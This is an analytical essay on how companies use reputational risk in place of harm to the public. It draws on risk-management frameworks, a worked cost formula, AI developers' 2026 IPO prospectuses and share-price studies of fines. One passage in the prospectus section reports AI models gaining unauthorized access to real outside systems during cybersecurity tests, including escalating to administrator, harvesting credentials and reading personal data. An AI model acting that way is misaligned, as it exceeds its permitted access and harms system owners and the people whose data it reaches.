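# Reputational risk as a corporate proxy for harm to the public

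## What reputational risk is and how it comes to stand for public harm

Reputational risk is the chance that an organization will lose customers, staff, capital or official permission because people think worse of it. Companies track it alongside fire, fraud, currency swings and other threats to their business. When a product or a plant could injure people outside the company, managers often record the backlash they expect from the press, customers, investors and regulators, but not the injury. The expected backlash is then a proxy, a quantity used in place of one that is harder to measure.

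Economists use the term externality for a cost that a firm's activity imposes on others and that the firm does not bear. Backlash can turn part of that cost into a loss for the firm. If the firm's loss always equaled the harm to the public, a manager could protect the public simply by protecting the firm's reputation. How far that holds depends on how firms record their risks and on what must happen before harm to the public causes the firm a loss.

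### How a company records a risk

Enterprise risk management is the company-wide process of listing, scoring and treating whatever could keep a firm from its objectives. One of the main frameworks comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body funded by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) sets out twenty principles for managing risk "in creating, preserving, and realizing value." They range from board oversight to identifying, scoring, ranking and reporting risks.

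A firm's risk register lists each risk, its likelihood, its impact and who is responsible for it. A danger left off the register has little chance of getting a budget, although COSO rightly insists that enterprise risk management is more than this list. *Enterprise Risk Management* (2018), a guide to environmental and social risks by COSO and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), says that each entry should name a possible event and the business objectives it would affect. Managers then rate the event's likelihood and impact and plot both on a grid called a heat map, with the most pressing risks in the top right corner. Eskom, the South African power utility, used a grid with six levels of consequence and five bands of likelihood.

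An invented entry for a chemical company, worded and scored along the lines of that guide, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The possibility of a solvent leak from the storage tanks, and the associated impacts on revenue and the site's permit |
| Cause | Aging valves |
| Likelihood | Medium: once every three to five years |
| Operational impact | Low: two days of lost output |
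| Reputational impact | High: neighbors in hospital, one to six months of press coverage, 3% of revenue lost |
| Response | Replace the valves; prepare a statement for the press |
| Owner | Site director |

The neighbors appear once, as the reason for the bad press, and nobody has scored their injuries. If reporters ignored the leak, the rating would drop to "low" even though just as many people would be in hospital.

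The sample scale that COSO and WBCSD print has the same feature at its top end. It defines a "catastrophic" risk as one that wipes out a set share of earnings or of the share price, brings more than six months of hostile international coverage along with lost revenue, drives away staff or strategic customers, or leads to heavy fines and litigation. The scale has no line for deaths. The lowest rating on the matching likelihood scale is once every five to ten years, which leaves little room for a disaster that a company might cause once in a century. Both scales are illustrations, with the percentages left blank, and practice varies. Some organizations, according to the guide, rate any significant safety incident as "high" even if they can't estimate the financial damage. Many companies have no full process. In a 2017 survey of 432 executives that the guide cites, 28% reported a complete formal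 process and 37% a partial one.

Real registers contain entries like the invented one. In 2000, England's funding council for higher education required every university to adopt risk management, and Huber (2011), in *The Risk University*, read a number of the resulting registers. One entry, on a continuing health and safety risk, listed the consequence as "serious financial and reputational damage" and did not mention anyone getting hurt. Financial and reputational risks topped every ranked list in the sample.

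Huber's explanation applies well beyond universities. The universities could not score the quality of teaching or research directly, so they looked for proxies that administrators could make decisions about. Reputation suited almost anything, and Huber calls it an "all-purpose tool". Staff tied it to property management, employees' statements to the press and a dirty classroom. The sample was small and included no companies, so it cannot show how common such entries are in business. It does show how an organization can arrive at them without cynicism, simply because it needs a number for something it cannot measure.

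### Whose loss the definitions cover

*Risk management* (2018), the general standard that the International Organization for Standardization publishes as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives," meaning the objectives of whichever organization is using the standard. It defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a decision, be affected by it or feel affected by it, which includes a neighbor who falls ill from inhaling a company's solvent. But it defines a consequence as an outcome "affecting objectives," so the neighbor's illness counts as a consequence only if it interferes with something the company wants.

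ISO does not specify what an organization's objectives should be. If a company made it an objective to injure nobody, the illness would count in its own right. The definition therefore allows a firm to ignore public harm but does not require it to. ISO is also revising the standard. Voting on a draft of the third edition, ISO's *Risk management* (2026), opened on January 7, 2026, and the committee in charge has set up a separate group on "societal risk management."

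COSO's 2017 definition is much the same. It describes risk as the possibility that events will "affect the achievement of strategy and business objectives." COSO and WBCSD quote this definition and give damage to reputation and a shortfall in revenue as examples of negative effects. They later describe reputational risk as an unacceptable difference between how an organization "wants and needs to be perceived" and how people perceive it. They suggest assessing that difference by monitoring the media and surveying stakeholders. Both methods measure opinion, so neither can detect a harm that nobody has heard of.

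The most detailed definition is in *Risk management* (2019), by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for supervising banks. It defines reputational risk as the risk arising from negative perception among customers, counterparties, shareholders, investors, debt-holders, market analysts, regulators and "other relevant parties." Such perception can damage a bank's ability to keep or win business relationships and to raise funds. Nearly everyone on that list either supervises the bank or deals with it. A counterparty, in the broad sense, is anyone who does business with a firm, whether as customer, supplier, employee, lender or investor. A third party is someone the firm can harm but who does no business with it. The definition could include third parties only as "other relevant parties," and it would then cover their opinion of the bank but not their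 own losses.

Two older banking definitions, both quoted by the trade magazine StrategicRisk, also focus on losses to the firm. European bank supervisors defined reputational risk as a risk to "earnings and capital." A US Federal Reserve paper by Perry and de Fontnouvelle defined it as the potential for negative publicity, "whether true or not," to cause a loss of customers, costly litigation or lower revenue. Including false publicity makes sense for a bank, since a false rumor can cause a run as quickly as a true one. But it also means that reputational risk can overstate or understate harm to the public, because a firm may lose a lot of money over harm it didn't cause and none over harm that never became known.

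Human rights due diligence is an established alternative. Companies use it to look for their own effects on people's rights, following principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, and they rate severity from the position of the people affected. COSO and WBCSD give the example of an indigenous group that a company's operations are harming and that has little chance of protesting successfully. An ordinary risk assessment would rate the danger of reputational damage as low, but human rights due diligence would rate the situation as severe.

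### How reputation became a category of risk

These frameworks were slow to include reputation. In February 2007 Robert Eccles, Scott Newquist and Roland Schatz complained in the *Harvard Business Review* that COSO's framework of the time covered almost every kind of risk except reputational risk, and that Basel II, the international capital rules for banks, deliberately excluded it. *Managing Reputation Risk*, the NC State ERM Initiative's summary of the article, recounts their example of a large, well-run drug company that had a formal system for operational and financial risks but handled its reputation informally, product by product. The three wrote that most big companies had little more than contingency plans for a crisis. They advised companies to measure public perception, compare it with actual performance, and close the gap, partly through investor relations and corporate communications.

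The financial crisis that began the same year gave bank supervisors a reason to act. Banks had sponsored off-balance-sheet vehicles, entities that held loans and securities outside the banks' own accounts. When markets seized up, some banks supported these vehicles with money that no contract obliged them to pay. Abandoning the vehicles' investors would have risked the banks' standing with their own funders. According to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, many banks had failed to recognize this exposure before 2007. The Committee responded by adding reputational risk to its rules for supervisors' review of a bank's own estimate of the capital it needs, as the news report *Basel Committee releases Basel II capital enhancements* described. *Do banks manage Reputational Risk*, a case study of the European Investment Bank, dates the Committee's definition to 2009.

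Reputational risk is in the banking rules because of losses that banks had suffered. It was not designed to measure what banks do to other people.

Power, Scheytt and colleagues (2009) give a broader, sociological account of its spread in *Reputational risk as a logic of organizing in late modernity*. They argue that risk management grew from a technical specialty into a mark of good governance, and that concern for reputation grew with it. They call this concern a "logic of organizing" because it shapes what an organization attends to in all its work. They trace it to the growing number of outside bodies that evaluate and rank organizations. Each new league table gives organizations a position they could lose, and they respond by protecting their reputation as an asset, in a defensive and legalistic way. The paper's evidence again comes from English universities, but the mechanism plausibly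 extends to companies, which are also rated by credit agencies and by firms that score environmental and social performance.

*A theory of risk colonization* (Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell, 2006) draws the distinction that matters most for the proxy, between societal and institutional risks. Societal risks are threats to members of society and their environment, while institutional risks are threats to the organization that manages the societal ones, or to the legitimacy of its rules and methods. Writing about regulators, Rothstein and colleagues argue that no regulator can prevent every accident, and that demands for transparency and accountability expose each failure, which makes failure dangerous to the regulator too. At first, talking in terms of risk helps, because an agency that has publicly put the yearly chance of a flood at 1% can point to that estimate when the flood comes. Later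 the two kinds of risk begin to conflict, and managing the institutional risk changes how the regulator deals with the societal one.

Rothstein and colleagues describe feedback loops between societal and institutional risk, with influence running both ways. Institutional risk can crowd out societal risk, which is what people often take the theory to mean, and a danger then gets attention in proportion to the trouble it could make for the organization. Paula Vene Smith, in a column for the trade magazine *Risk & Insurance*, describes something close to this on American campuses. When an employee has behaved abusively, administrators may think first of the institution's name and turn to avoiding litigation and wording the announcement, a framing that "can neglect more direct issues, like the safety of minor children." But an agency that fears for its own position may also look harder at a danger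 it had neglected.

Applying this to companies takes an extra step, because a company usually has no mandate to manage societal risk beyond what the law requires. A regulator does have that mandate, though worry about institutional risk may distract it. A company starts its risk management with institutional risk and considers harm to society only if something connects the two.

### From harm to cost

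Harm to the public becomes a cost to the firm in four steps. First, somebody has to notice the harm. Second, people have to blame it on the firm rather than on a rival, the victims or bad luck. Third, counterparties or officials have to react in a way that costs the firm money. For example, customers can leave and lenders can charge more interest. IRMI's *reputational risk*, an entry in an insurance-industry glossary, adds that a tarnished name can sway jurors in a lawsuit, local officials ruling on a new building and reporters covering the company. Finally, the cost has to arrive, and the longer it takes, the less it weighs in managers' decisions today.

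A simple formula puts the steps together:

cost to firm = H × n × a × r × d

H is the harm in dollars, n is the chance that anyone notices it, and a is the chance that people who notice it blame the firm. The factor r is the firm's loss per dollar of harm if they do blame it, and d is the discount for delay. The loss in r includes fines and compensation as well as lost business. The reputational loss proper excludes such direct costs, and researchers estimate it from share prices. If n, a, r and d all equaled 1, the firm's loss would equal the harm it did. Only r can exceed 1, as when a small harm causes a large scandal.

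Take two harms of $1 billion each. All the inputs are invented, and serve only to show how the factors combine.

| | Harm to customers, noticed at once | Harm to strangers, surfacing after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| H: harm | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| n: chance that someone notices | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| a: chance that people then blame the firm | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| r: firm's loss per dollar of harm | 0.5 | 0.1 |
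| d: discount for delay | 1 | 0.149 |
| Cost to firm | about $405 million | about $0.9 million |

The discount in the second column assumes the firm wants a 10% yearly return on its money. A dollar due in 20 years is then worth 1 ÷ 1.10²⁰ today, or about 15 cents.

The public loses the same amount in both cases, but the firm's expected cost differs by a factor of roughly 450. None of the inputs in the second column is extreme. The gap is hard to close because it comes from multiplying four moderate differences, of about 3, 4.5, 5 and 6.7 times. If a reform abolished the delay, so that the firm paid for the harm to strangers on the day it happened, the firm's cost would rise from $0.9 million to $6 million, still under 2% of what it would pay for harming its customers. Raising any one of the other three factors to its level in the first column would increase the cost by less.

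The difference affects what a firm will spend. Imagine a safety measure that costs $50 million and is certain to prevent the harm. A company that considers only its own finances will buy the measure to prevent the harm to customers, and come out $355 million ahead. It won't buy the measure to prevent the harm to strangers, because it would spend $50 million to save less than $1 million. Society would gain a net $950 million in either case. If the harm is only possible, the public benefit and the firm's saving both shrink in proportion to its likelihood, so the relative difference between the two cases stays the same.

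The formula treats r as a constant, so that twice the harm costs the firm twice as much, which cannot remain true once the loss approaches everything the firm owns. It also gives a cost of zero when there is no harm, so it does not cover the false rumors included in the Federal Reserve paper's definition. Nor does it account for a firm's ability to change n and a through its own conduct, since managers partly control what outsiders find out. Even so, it replaces the vague question of whether companies care about their reputation with four narrower ones that evidence can settle.

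### The case for the proxy

Backlash has the advantage of speed. A lawsuit or a new regulation can take years, while customers can stop buying the day they read the news. Backlash doesn't require a statute or an agency with jurisdiction over every country where the company sells. In the 1980s, for example, people boycotted Nestlé over its marketing of baby formula in emerging countries, one of the cases that COSO and WBCSD list. Backlash can also respond to harm to strangers, if enough of the company's customers care about them.

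A company can also face backlash for conduct that is still legal. IRMI points out that a company with high greenhouse gas emissions may be breaking no rule and still suffer when people condemn it. For new technologies, this may be the proxy's most valuable feature, because laws tend to follow accidents, and a manager who fears bad publicity has a reason to act before the first accident.

Inside the company, the proxy gives people who worry about public harm an argument that their colleagues will accept. *Opportunity Platforms and Safety Nets*, by Fombrun, Gardberg and Barnett, starts from the observation that doing good is costly and that investors and analysts examine what public companies spend. A manager who wants to pay for it needs a justification, and shareholders recognize the firm's standing with its employees and neighbors as one. Reputational risk can also be easier to state in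 monetary terms. Companies told WBCSD that the difficulty of doing this was one reason why issues from their sustainability reports were so often missing from their risk disclosures. A manager who warns that residents may fall ill is competing for money with colleagues who can put dollar figures on currency losses and late deliveries. Warning of a 3% loss of revenue gives the manager a comparable figure and can secure the money for new valves, which protect residents equally well even if the site director's concern was press coverage.

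The proxy also doesn't have to be accurate to be useful. If n × a × r × d came to 0.01 for every harm a company could do, its managers would spend far too little on safety overall, but they would still rank the dangers correctly and deal with the worst first. A fine or tax set at the right multiple could make up the shortfall. But if the product varies from one harm to the next, the ranking can be wrong. With the invented figures above and r held constant, a slow harm to strangers would have to reach about $450 billion to rank equally with a $1 billion harm to customers.

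## How AI companies describe public harm to investors

Companies rarely publish their risk registers. The nearest public equivalent is the list of "risk factors" that a company gives investors in its annual report and its prospectus, the document that describes its shares to potential buyers. AI has become a standard item on these lists since 2023. In 2026 two AI developers, SpaceX and Anthropic, sold shares to the public for the first time and had to describe the dangers of their own products.

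### AI in the annual reports of large companies

*7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, an October 2025 press release from The Conference Board, a business research group, covers the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US-listed companies. In annual reports available by mid-August 2025, 72% of these companies described AI as a material risk, meaning one that could matter to an investor's decision, up from 12% in 2023. The number of companies doing so rose from 14 to 63 in finance, from 5 to 47 in health care and from 8 to 48 among industrial firms.

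Companies cited reputational risk most often, at 38%, ahead of cybersecurity at 20%. But much of that risk has little to do with harm to the public. The largest group, 45 companies, worried about how they would look if their AI projects failed to deliver or worked poorly with existing systems. A bank that spends heavily on software nobody uses may look bad without hurting anyone outside the bank. Another 42 companies worried about mistakes in consumer tools, such as wrong or inappropriate answers, and 24 worried about mishandling personal data. Those failures could hurt people, though mostly those who already deal with the company.

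Harm to strangers is harder to find in the figures. The closest category is the six companies that raised unsettled legal questions, including who is liable when an autonomous AI system causes harm. The six include companies worried about copyright in training data.

These figures count mentions, so they do not measure how large or likely the dangers are. Part of the jump from 12% to 72% probably reflects imitation, since a company looks careless if it leaves out a risk that all its rivals list. Most of the companies use AI rather than build it, so the developers' own filings are a better place to look for descriptions of large-scale harm.

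### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on October 26, 2026. Its shares began trading on November 19 after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The risk factors in Anthropic's SEC filing are unusually long. They fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus, according to the Associated Press article *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts their length at 69,800 words, more than four times the 15,600 in the filing with which Meta went public. All those pages describe events that could "adversely affect our reputation and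 brand," which the filing lists before the company's business and finances (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes more passages. For each of five Anthropic warnings, the table lists the harm, the people who would bear it, and the loss to the company.

| Subject | Harm named | Who bears it | Loss to Anthropic | Reported by |
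|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident at any AI developer | "a significant safety incident" | Nobody named | Damage to the industry's reputation, public backlash, regulation | Ortutay |
| Data centers | Environmental impact, use of land, water and scarce power | Nobody named | New requirements or charges from regulators | Ortutay |
| Misuse for weapons | Help in developing chemical or biological weapons | Nobody named | Unspecified harm to the company if misuse causes damage | ABC News, Ortutay |
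| Advanced AI without proper safeguards | "catastrophic or existential risks" | Humanity | Only the general warning about reputation and finances | ABC News |
| Concentration of power and wealth | Less trust, harm to society, an unstable world order | Society | None in that sentence | Nolan |

The warning about data centers most closely resembles the solvent leak in the invented risk register. Anthropic writes that building them "has prompted public controversy and regulatory scrutiny," and then lists what the controversy is about. The controversy is the threat to investors. If a data center reduced a town's water supply and nobody complained, this passage would give an investor no reason to worry.

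In the passage on accidents, Anthropic expects to lose money even if its own models cause no harm. It writes that an incident involving "any frontier AI," meaning any of the most capable models, could lead to a backlash against the whole industry. The passage does not describe the incident, so the same terms for the resulting losses would apply to a stolen database or a thousand deaths.

Blame that spreads in this way gives each company a good reason to want safety rules that bind everyone, but no extra reason to be careful itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that five companies develop frontier AI, and that an accident costs the company responsible $10 billion and each of the other four $3 billion. A company deciding whether to pay for a precaution against its own accident will count the $10 billion and ignore the $12 billion that its rivals would lose. However careful it is, it will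 also lose $3 billion whenever a rival has such an accident.

Anthropic also warns that its models could improve faster than its safety measures. According to Ortutay, it told investors that this could make "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" more likely. The list groups events that might injure people with two kinds of trouble for the business, as if all three were the same kind of risk. Mills points to the commercial pressure behind this risk. Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends largely on having the best models and that this aim could conflict with its safety practices.

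Anthropic's prospectus does describe humanity as a victim in its passage on existential risk. But the company writes only that "concerns have been raised," both internally and by outside researchers and officials, without stating whether it agrees. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that existential risk comes up "briefly only in the passive voice" and accuses the company of downplaying the danger "quite a lot." Mills, on the other hand, calls the company's disclosures "the wildest IPO risk factors in history" (an IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public).

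The two judgments are compatible. Mills compares Anthropic with other companies that have gone public, and considers it the first in modern history to go to such extremes. Mowshowitz writes for readers who already know what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere. Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A sentence about concerns that people have raised is mild compared with that estimate. Anthropic is more direct about AI systems that act on their own. It writes that there is "a risk" that such systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale," though it does not specify whom they would harm.

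The sentence on concentration of power is a partial exception to the pattern. As Nolan quotes it, Anthropic writes that AI could "erode trust, harm society, and destabilize the geopolitical order," without mentioning any harm to itself. A company can therefore describe public harm in a prospectus without tying it to harm to the company, at least in a single sentence.

A prospectus can also contain facts that are useful to people who don't invest. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to outside parties' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to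 evade oversight. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, a week after the first filing, the company added that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy for how far AI is speeding up progress. Most risk factors give no time frame, so "imminently" is a strong word, and the warning is as useful to the public as it is to investors.

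Anthropic also expects some reputational harm from restraint. It warns that its dispute with the Pentagon, which followed its refusal to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance, could damage its reputation. If Anthropic was right to refuse, a risk manager who treated every reputational loss as a sign of harm to the public would wrongly count that refusal as harmful.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, merged with the AI developer xAI early in 2026, so its prospectus had to cover xAI's chatbot, Grok. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes the passage on a "Spicy" mode for generated images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice. SpaceX warns that offering such features may increase the risk of seven things:

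- regulatory scrutiny
- enforcement actions
- litigation
- claims of harm
- reputational damage
- backlash from users or advertisers
- limits on where, and through which partners, it can sell its products

Harm to people appears only once, in the phrase "claims of harm." If the features hurt someone who never made a claim, that harm would not add to any of the seven items unless the press or a regulator took up the case.

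Elsewhere, the prospectus alludes to the people in the images. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* quotes the phrase "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery," which implies a victim who did not agree to it. But SpaceX mentions the imagery because it might bring reputational damage and backlash. The company also disclosed that authorities in the United States and abroad were investigating allegations that people had used Grok to make sexualized images of minors, and that it faced lawsuits over them. Here the harm is specific and the victims are children, but the loss to the company is the cost of the investigations and lawsuits.

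The Grok passage differs from Anthropic's warnings about runaway AI because it concerns features that the company built on purpose. SpaceX foresaw the backlash and wrote it down but kept offering the features, so a company can evidently identify a reputational risk correctly and still decide that the product is worth offering. The risk may have had some influence, since PC Gamer notes that the features have gained additional safeguards and paywall restrictions since their release.

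SpaceX gave much less attention than Anthropic to public opinion of AI in general. Gizmodo found no apparent mention in the prospectus of opposition to AI as such, although AI was arguably the main source of future revenue it described. SpaceX mentioned its reliance on natural gas as a regulatory matter rather than a possible cause of public anger over pollution.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the listing had slipped to 2027 (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). The best available comparison is a prospectus-like document that OpenAI gave to investors in a funding round early in 2026 and that CNBC has seen.

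OpenAI disclosed to investors at least 14 lawsuits by ChatGPT users or their relatives, who blame its products for "mental illness leading to suicide, death or other injury." The harm and the people who bear it are clearer here than in most of the passages from Anthropic and SpaceX because these people sued. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, and the lawsuits don't show how many of them were harmed, since some families may have grieved without suing. OpenAI said it was reviewing the cases in light of its safeguards and the "complex nature of the causes of mental illness." The point about complex causes is an argument about blame, since the company has less to pay for if an illness had other causes.

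### What securities law does to the wording

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that every harm in Anthropic's prospectus appears as a possible cost to Anthropic. That is accurate apart from a few sentences, but this framing is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers care about. A company that wants to sell shares in the United States must disclose the risks to investors, as Ortutay points out, so the people who draft the risk factors have to connect each harm to a loss for the company. An OpenAI spokesperson similarly called the document that CNBC saw a standard legal-risk disclosure, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*.

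An AI company's warnings to investors about harms that "could adversely affect our business" may not show whether its managers count deaths and injuries directly when they decide whether to release a model, or count only the expected backlash. Either kind of company would hire securities lawyers and could end up with pages of such warnings. If 95% of companies of each kind would produce them, a reader who started out thinking the two kinds equally likely should still think so after reading them.

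Documents that the law leaves managers free to word are better evidence of how they think than a prospectus is. The university registers that Huber read are an example, because no securities lawyer shaped their wording. For an AI company, the equivalents would be its internal risk register, its safety budget and the minutes of meetings where managers decided whether to release a model.

Anthropic's prospectus contains evidence against the cynical reading. The company is a public benefit corporation, which legally obliges it to weigh other interests against profit. It tells investors on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance their financial interests against "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct" and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity." The wording remained in Anthropic's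 *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), two days before trading began. Under ISO's definition of risk, a company with this objective would have to count harm to humanity as a risk even if it cost the company nothing.

However, a duty to balance interests does not settle how much weight each one gets. Chakravorti notes that Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect, and says that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results. OpenAI, also a public benefit corporation, listed that structure as a risk to its investors, according to CNBC. A company's promise to consider the public could reduce shareholders' returns.

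The differences between the filings are somewhat more informative than their shared wording, because both companies were subject to the same law. The State of AI, a website, predicted in September that Anthropic would describe catastrophic risk in terms of regulation, reputational harm and liability. Anthropic did so, but it also wrote plainly of existential risks to humanity, which the legal requirement to describe possible losses to investors does not fully explain. The reason may be sincere concern. It may also be marketing, since Ortutay observes that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasizing safety, and a company that sells itself as the careful developer has less to lose than others by describing the danger.

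The risks a company omits from its disclosures to investors can be more informative than the ones it lists. Adding a risk takes only a few lines, while omitting one can lead to a lawsuit from investors who lose money, so lawyers tend to include anything that might plausibly hurt the company. If a harm is missing from 69,800 words of disclosure, the lawyers may have overlooked it, but more likely they saw no way for it to become a significant cost to the company.

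Chakravorti looked for gaps in Anthropic's prospectus by comparing it with a register of 103 AI risks that he assembled with the charity Oxfam. He found that the prospectus left out, among others, a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who labeled traumatic content. These two are poor examples of risks Anthropic should have listed as its own, because the Dutch case predates Claude and the Kenyan worker was labeling content for OpenAI.

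Chakravorti's other, stronger example is that doctors who rely on AI can lose skills, and he cites a case from Poland. According to him, Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of skills, although its own products could easily cause both. A patient whose doctor misses a tumor will probably never learn that the doctor used to be better at finding them, and has even less reason to trace the mistake to a software company.

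## Whether harming strangers costs a firm its reputation

A company correctly blamed for a harm will pay whatever fine or compensation the law demands, but whether it loses more depends largely on who was hurt. Economists who study share prices find that companies lose a great deal when they cheat their own customers or investors. When companies harm people they don't do business with, they seem to lose little beyond their legal costs.

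### Reputation as better terms of trade

In everyday speech, a company's reputation is what people think of it. Economists often use the word more narrowly, to mean the value of the better terms that counterparties offer a company they trust. Customers pay more for its products, suppliers ship goods without demanding cash up front, and lenders charge it less interest. A company loses reputation in this sense only when those terms get worse.

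Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when such a reputation keeps a firm honest. They imagine a market where managers care only about money, no courts enforce contracts, and customers can't judge a product's quality until they have bought it. A firm can sell shoddy goods at the price of good ones, but only once, because customers tell one another and all of them stop buying.

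Perfect word of mouth turns out not to be enough. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making good products, an honest firm earns nothing extra from its loyal customers, so it loses nothing when they leave, and it will cheat. Honesty pays only if customers pay a premium above cost. If they buy once a year, the firm keeps its promises as long as

one-off profit from cheating ÷ yearly profit from honesty < (1 + i) ÷ i

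where i is the yearly interest rate. At 5%, the right-hand side is 21. A firm that earns $10 million a year from its good name would turn down a chance to make $150 million by cheating its customers, but would accept $250 million.

A firm can harm strangers without damaging its reputation with its customers. The finance economist Jonathan Karpoff, in his 2012 survey *Does Reputation Work to Discipline Corporate Misconduct?*, gives the example of an electroplating firm whose dumping hurts fishermen but not its customers. The customers still get well-plated metal parts, perhaps at a lower price, and have no reason to offer the firm worse terms. If this firm also earned $10 million a year from its good name and expected no fine, it would refuse to cheat its customers for $150 million but would dump its waste to save $1 million, because dumping would put none of the $10 million a year at risk.

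Customers dependably punish a firm that cheats them because it is in their own interest. Nobody has to persuade a customer to leave a firm that sold him faulty parts. If the firm instead pollutes a river and harms fishermen, a customer who leaves on their behalf has the trouble of finding another supplier, and his departure alone won't clean up the river. He would be better off if other customers did the boycotting. Boycotts on behalf of strangers do happen, as Nestlé found, but somebody has to organize them.

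Harm to strangers could still worsen the terms a firm gets from customers, employees and investors in two ways. Some of them care about strangers enough to give something up for them. Others may take the harm as a warning that the firm could harm them too, since a firm that cuts corners with its waste may also cut corners with its products. Economists can't determine from theory how strong these effects are, so they have looked for them in share prices.

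### How researchers find reputation in a share price

An event study measures how a share price moves on a piece of news, compared with how it would have been expected to move. Researchers first use several months of earlier prices to estimate how the share usually follows the market. They then calculate

abnormal return = share's return − (α + β × market's return)

where α is the share's usual daily drift and β is its usual response to the market. If α is zero, β is 1, the market rises 1% and the share falls 2%, the abnormal return is −3%. For a company worth $1 billion, the news has wiped out $30 million.

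Researchers subtract fines, compensation and any other direct costs they can measure from that loss, and call the remainder the reputational loss.

To estimate the reputational loss from accounting fraud, researchers must also subtract the amount by which false accounts had inflated the share price. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, found that companies lost 38% of their market value on average when news of such fraud came out. On their estimates, a company worth $1 billion would lose $380 million: about $93 million from the correction of the inflated price, $33 million from expected legal penalties, and the remaining $253 million or so from lost reputation, which is more than seven times the legal penalties.

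An earlier study by Karpoff and John Lott (1993) covered fraud by companies against private parties. The University of Washington, where Karpoff taught, reports that the companies' shares lost $60.8 million on average and that legal costs accounted for only 5.5% of the loss.

A weakness of the method is that the remainder contains everything researchers failed to subtract. If a company has to give up a profitable practice, for example, the lost profit will look like lost reputation. But this also makes the method useful for detecting backlash. If investors expect a boycott, mass resignations or trouble borrowing, the remainder includes the expected cost even if researchers never looked for it.

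### Fines for financial misconduct in Britain

In the United States, news of a company's misconduct often comes out over several years, through leaks, investigations, charges and lawsuits, so it is hard to tell when investors learned what. Britain offered a much cleaner test. Until 2011, the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange normally announced nothing until they had finished an investigation and set the penalty, and shareholders almost never sued, so investors usually learned about the offense and its full legal cost on the same day.

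In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015) collected 341 announcements from 2001 to January 2011, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped cases in which the news had leaked, the compensation was unknown, or something else had happened to the company at the same time, which left 40.

In 26 of these cases the company had wronged its own customers or investors, for instance by selling unsuitable financial products or delaying news that shareholders were entitled to. In the other 14 it had wronged third parties. The table shows averages as a share of the company's market value, with price changes measured over the three days around the announcement.

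| | Wrongs to customers or investors (26 cases) | Wrongs to third parties (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share price | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0 |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None (a gain of 0.43%) |

The gains in the right-hand column are small enough to be due to chance, but the difference in price reactions between the two groups is statistically significant. Fines were slightly higher for wrongs to third parties, so regulators evidently took those wrongs seriously. Armour and colleagues suggest that investors may even have been relieved to learn that the company hadn't cheated its customers.

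The paper is best known for finding that reputational losses are nearly nine times as large as fines, a comparison that leaves out compensation. Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss averaged 1.41% of market value, while fines averaged 0.15% and compensation 0.12%, so the loss was about five times fines and compensation combined. The paper's conclusion applies the figure of nine to that combined total, which its own averages don't support.

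The size of the customer effect also depends on which cases are included. When Armour and colleagues restored nearly all the cases they had dropped, bringing the total to 80, the average price fall for wrongs to customers and investors shrank from 2.62% to 1.32%. In the original 40 cases, the gap in reputational loss between these wrongs and wrongs to strangers narrowed from 2.8 to 1.5 percentage points, but remained significant, after they allowed for company size, the size of the penalty, the financial crisis and whether the firm was in finance. They also checked whether the loss they attributed to reputation was instead lost profit from banned practices. If it were, it should have been larger for clearly profitable offenses, such as mis-selling, than for offenses like poor protection of customers' data, but they found no significant difference.

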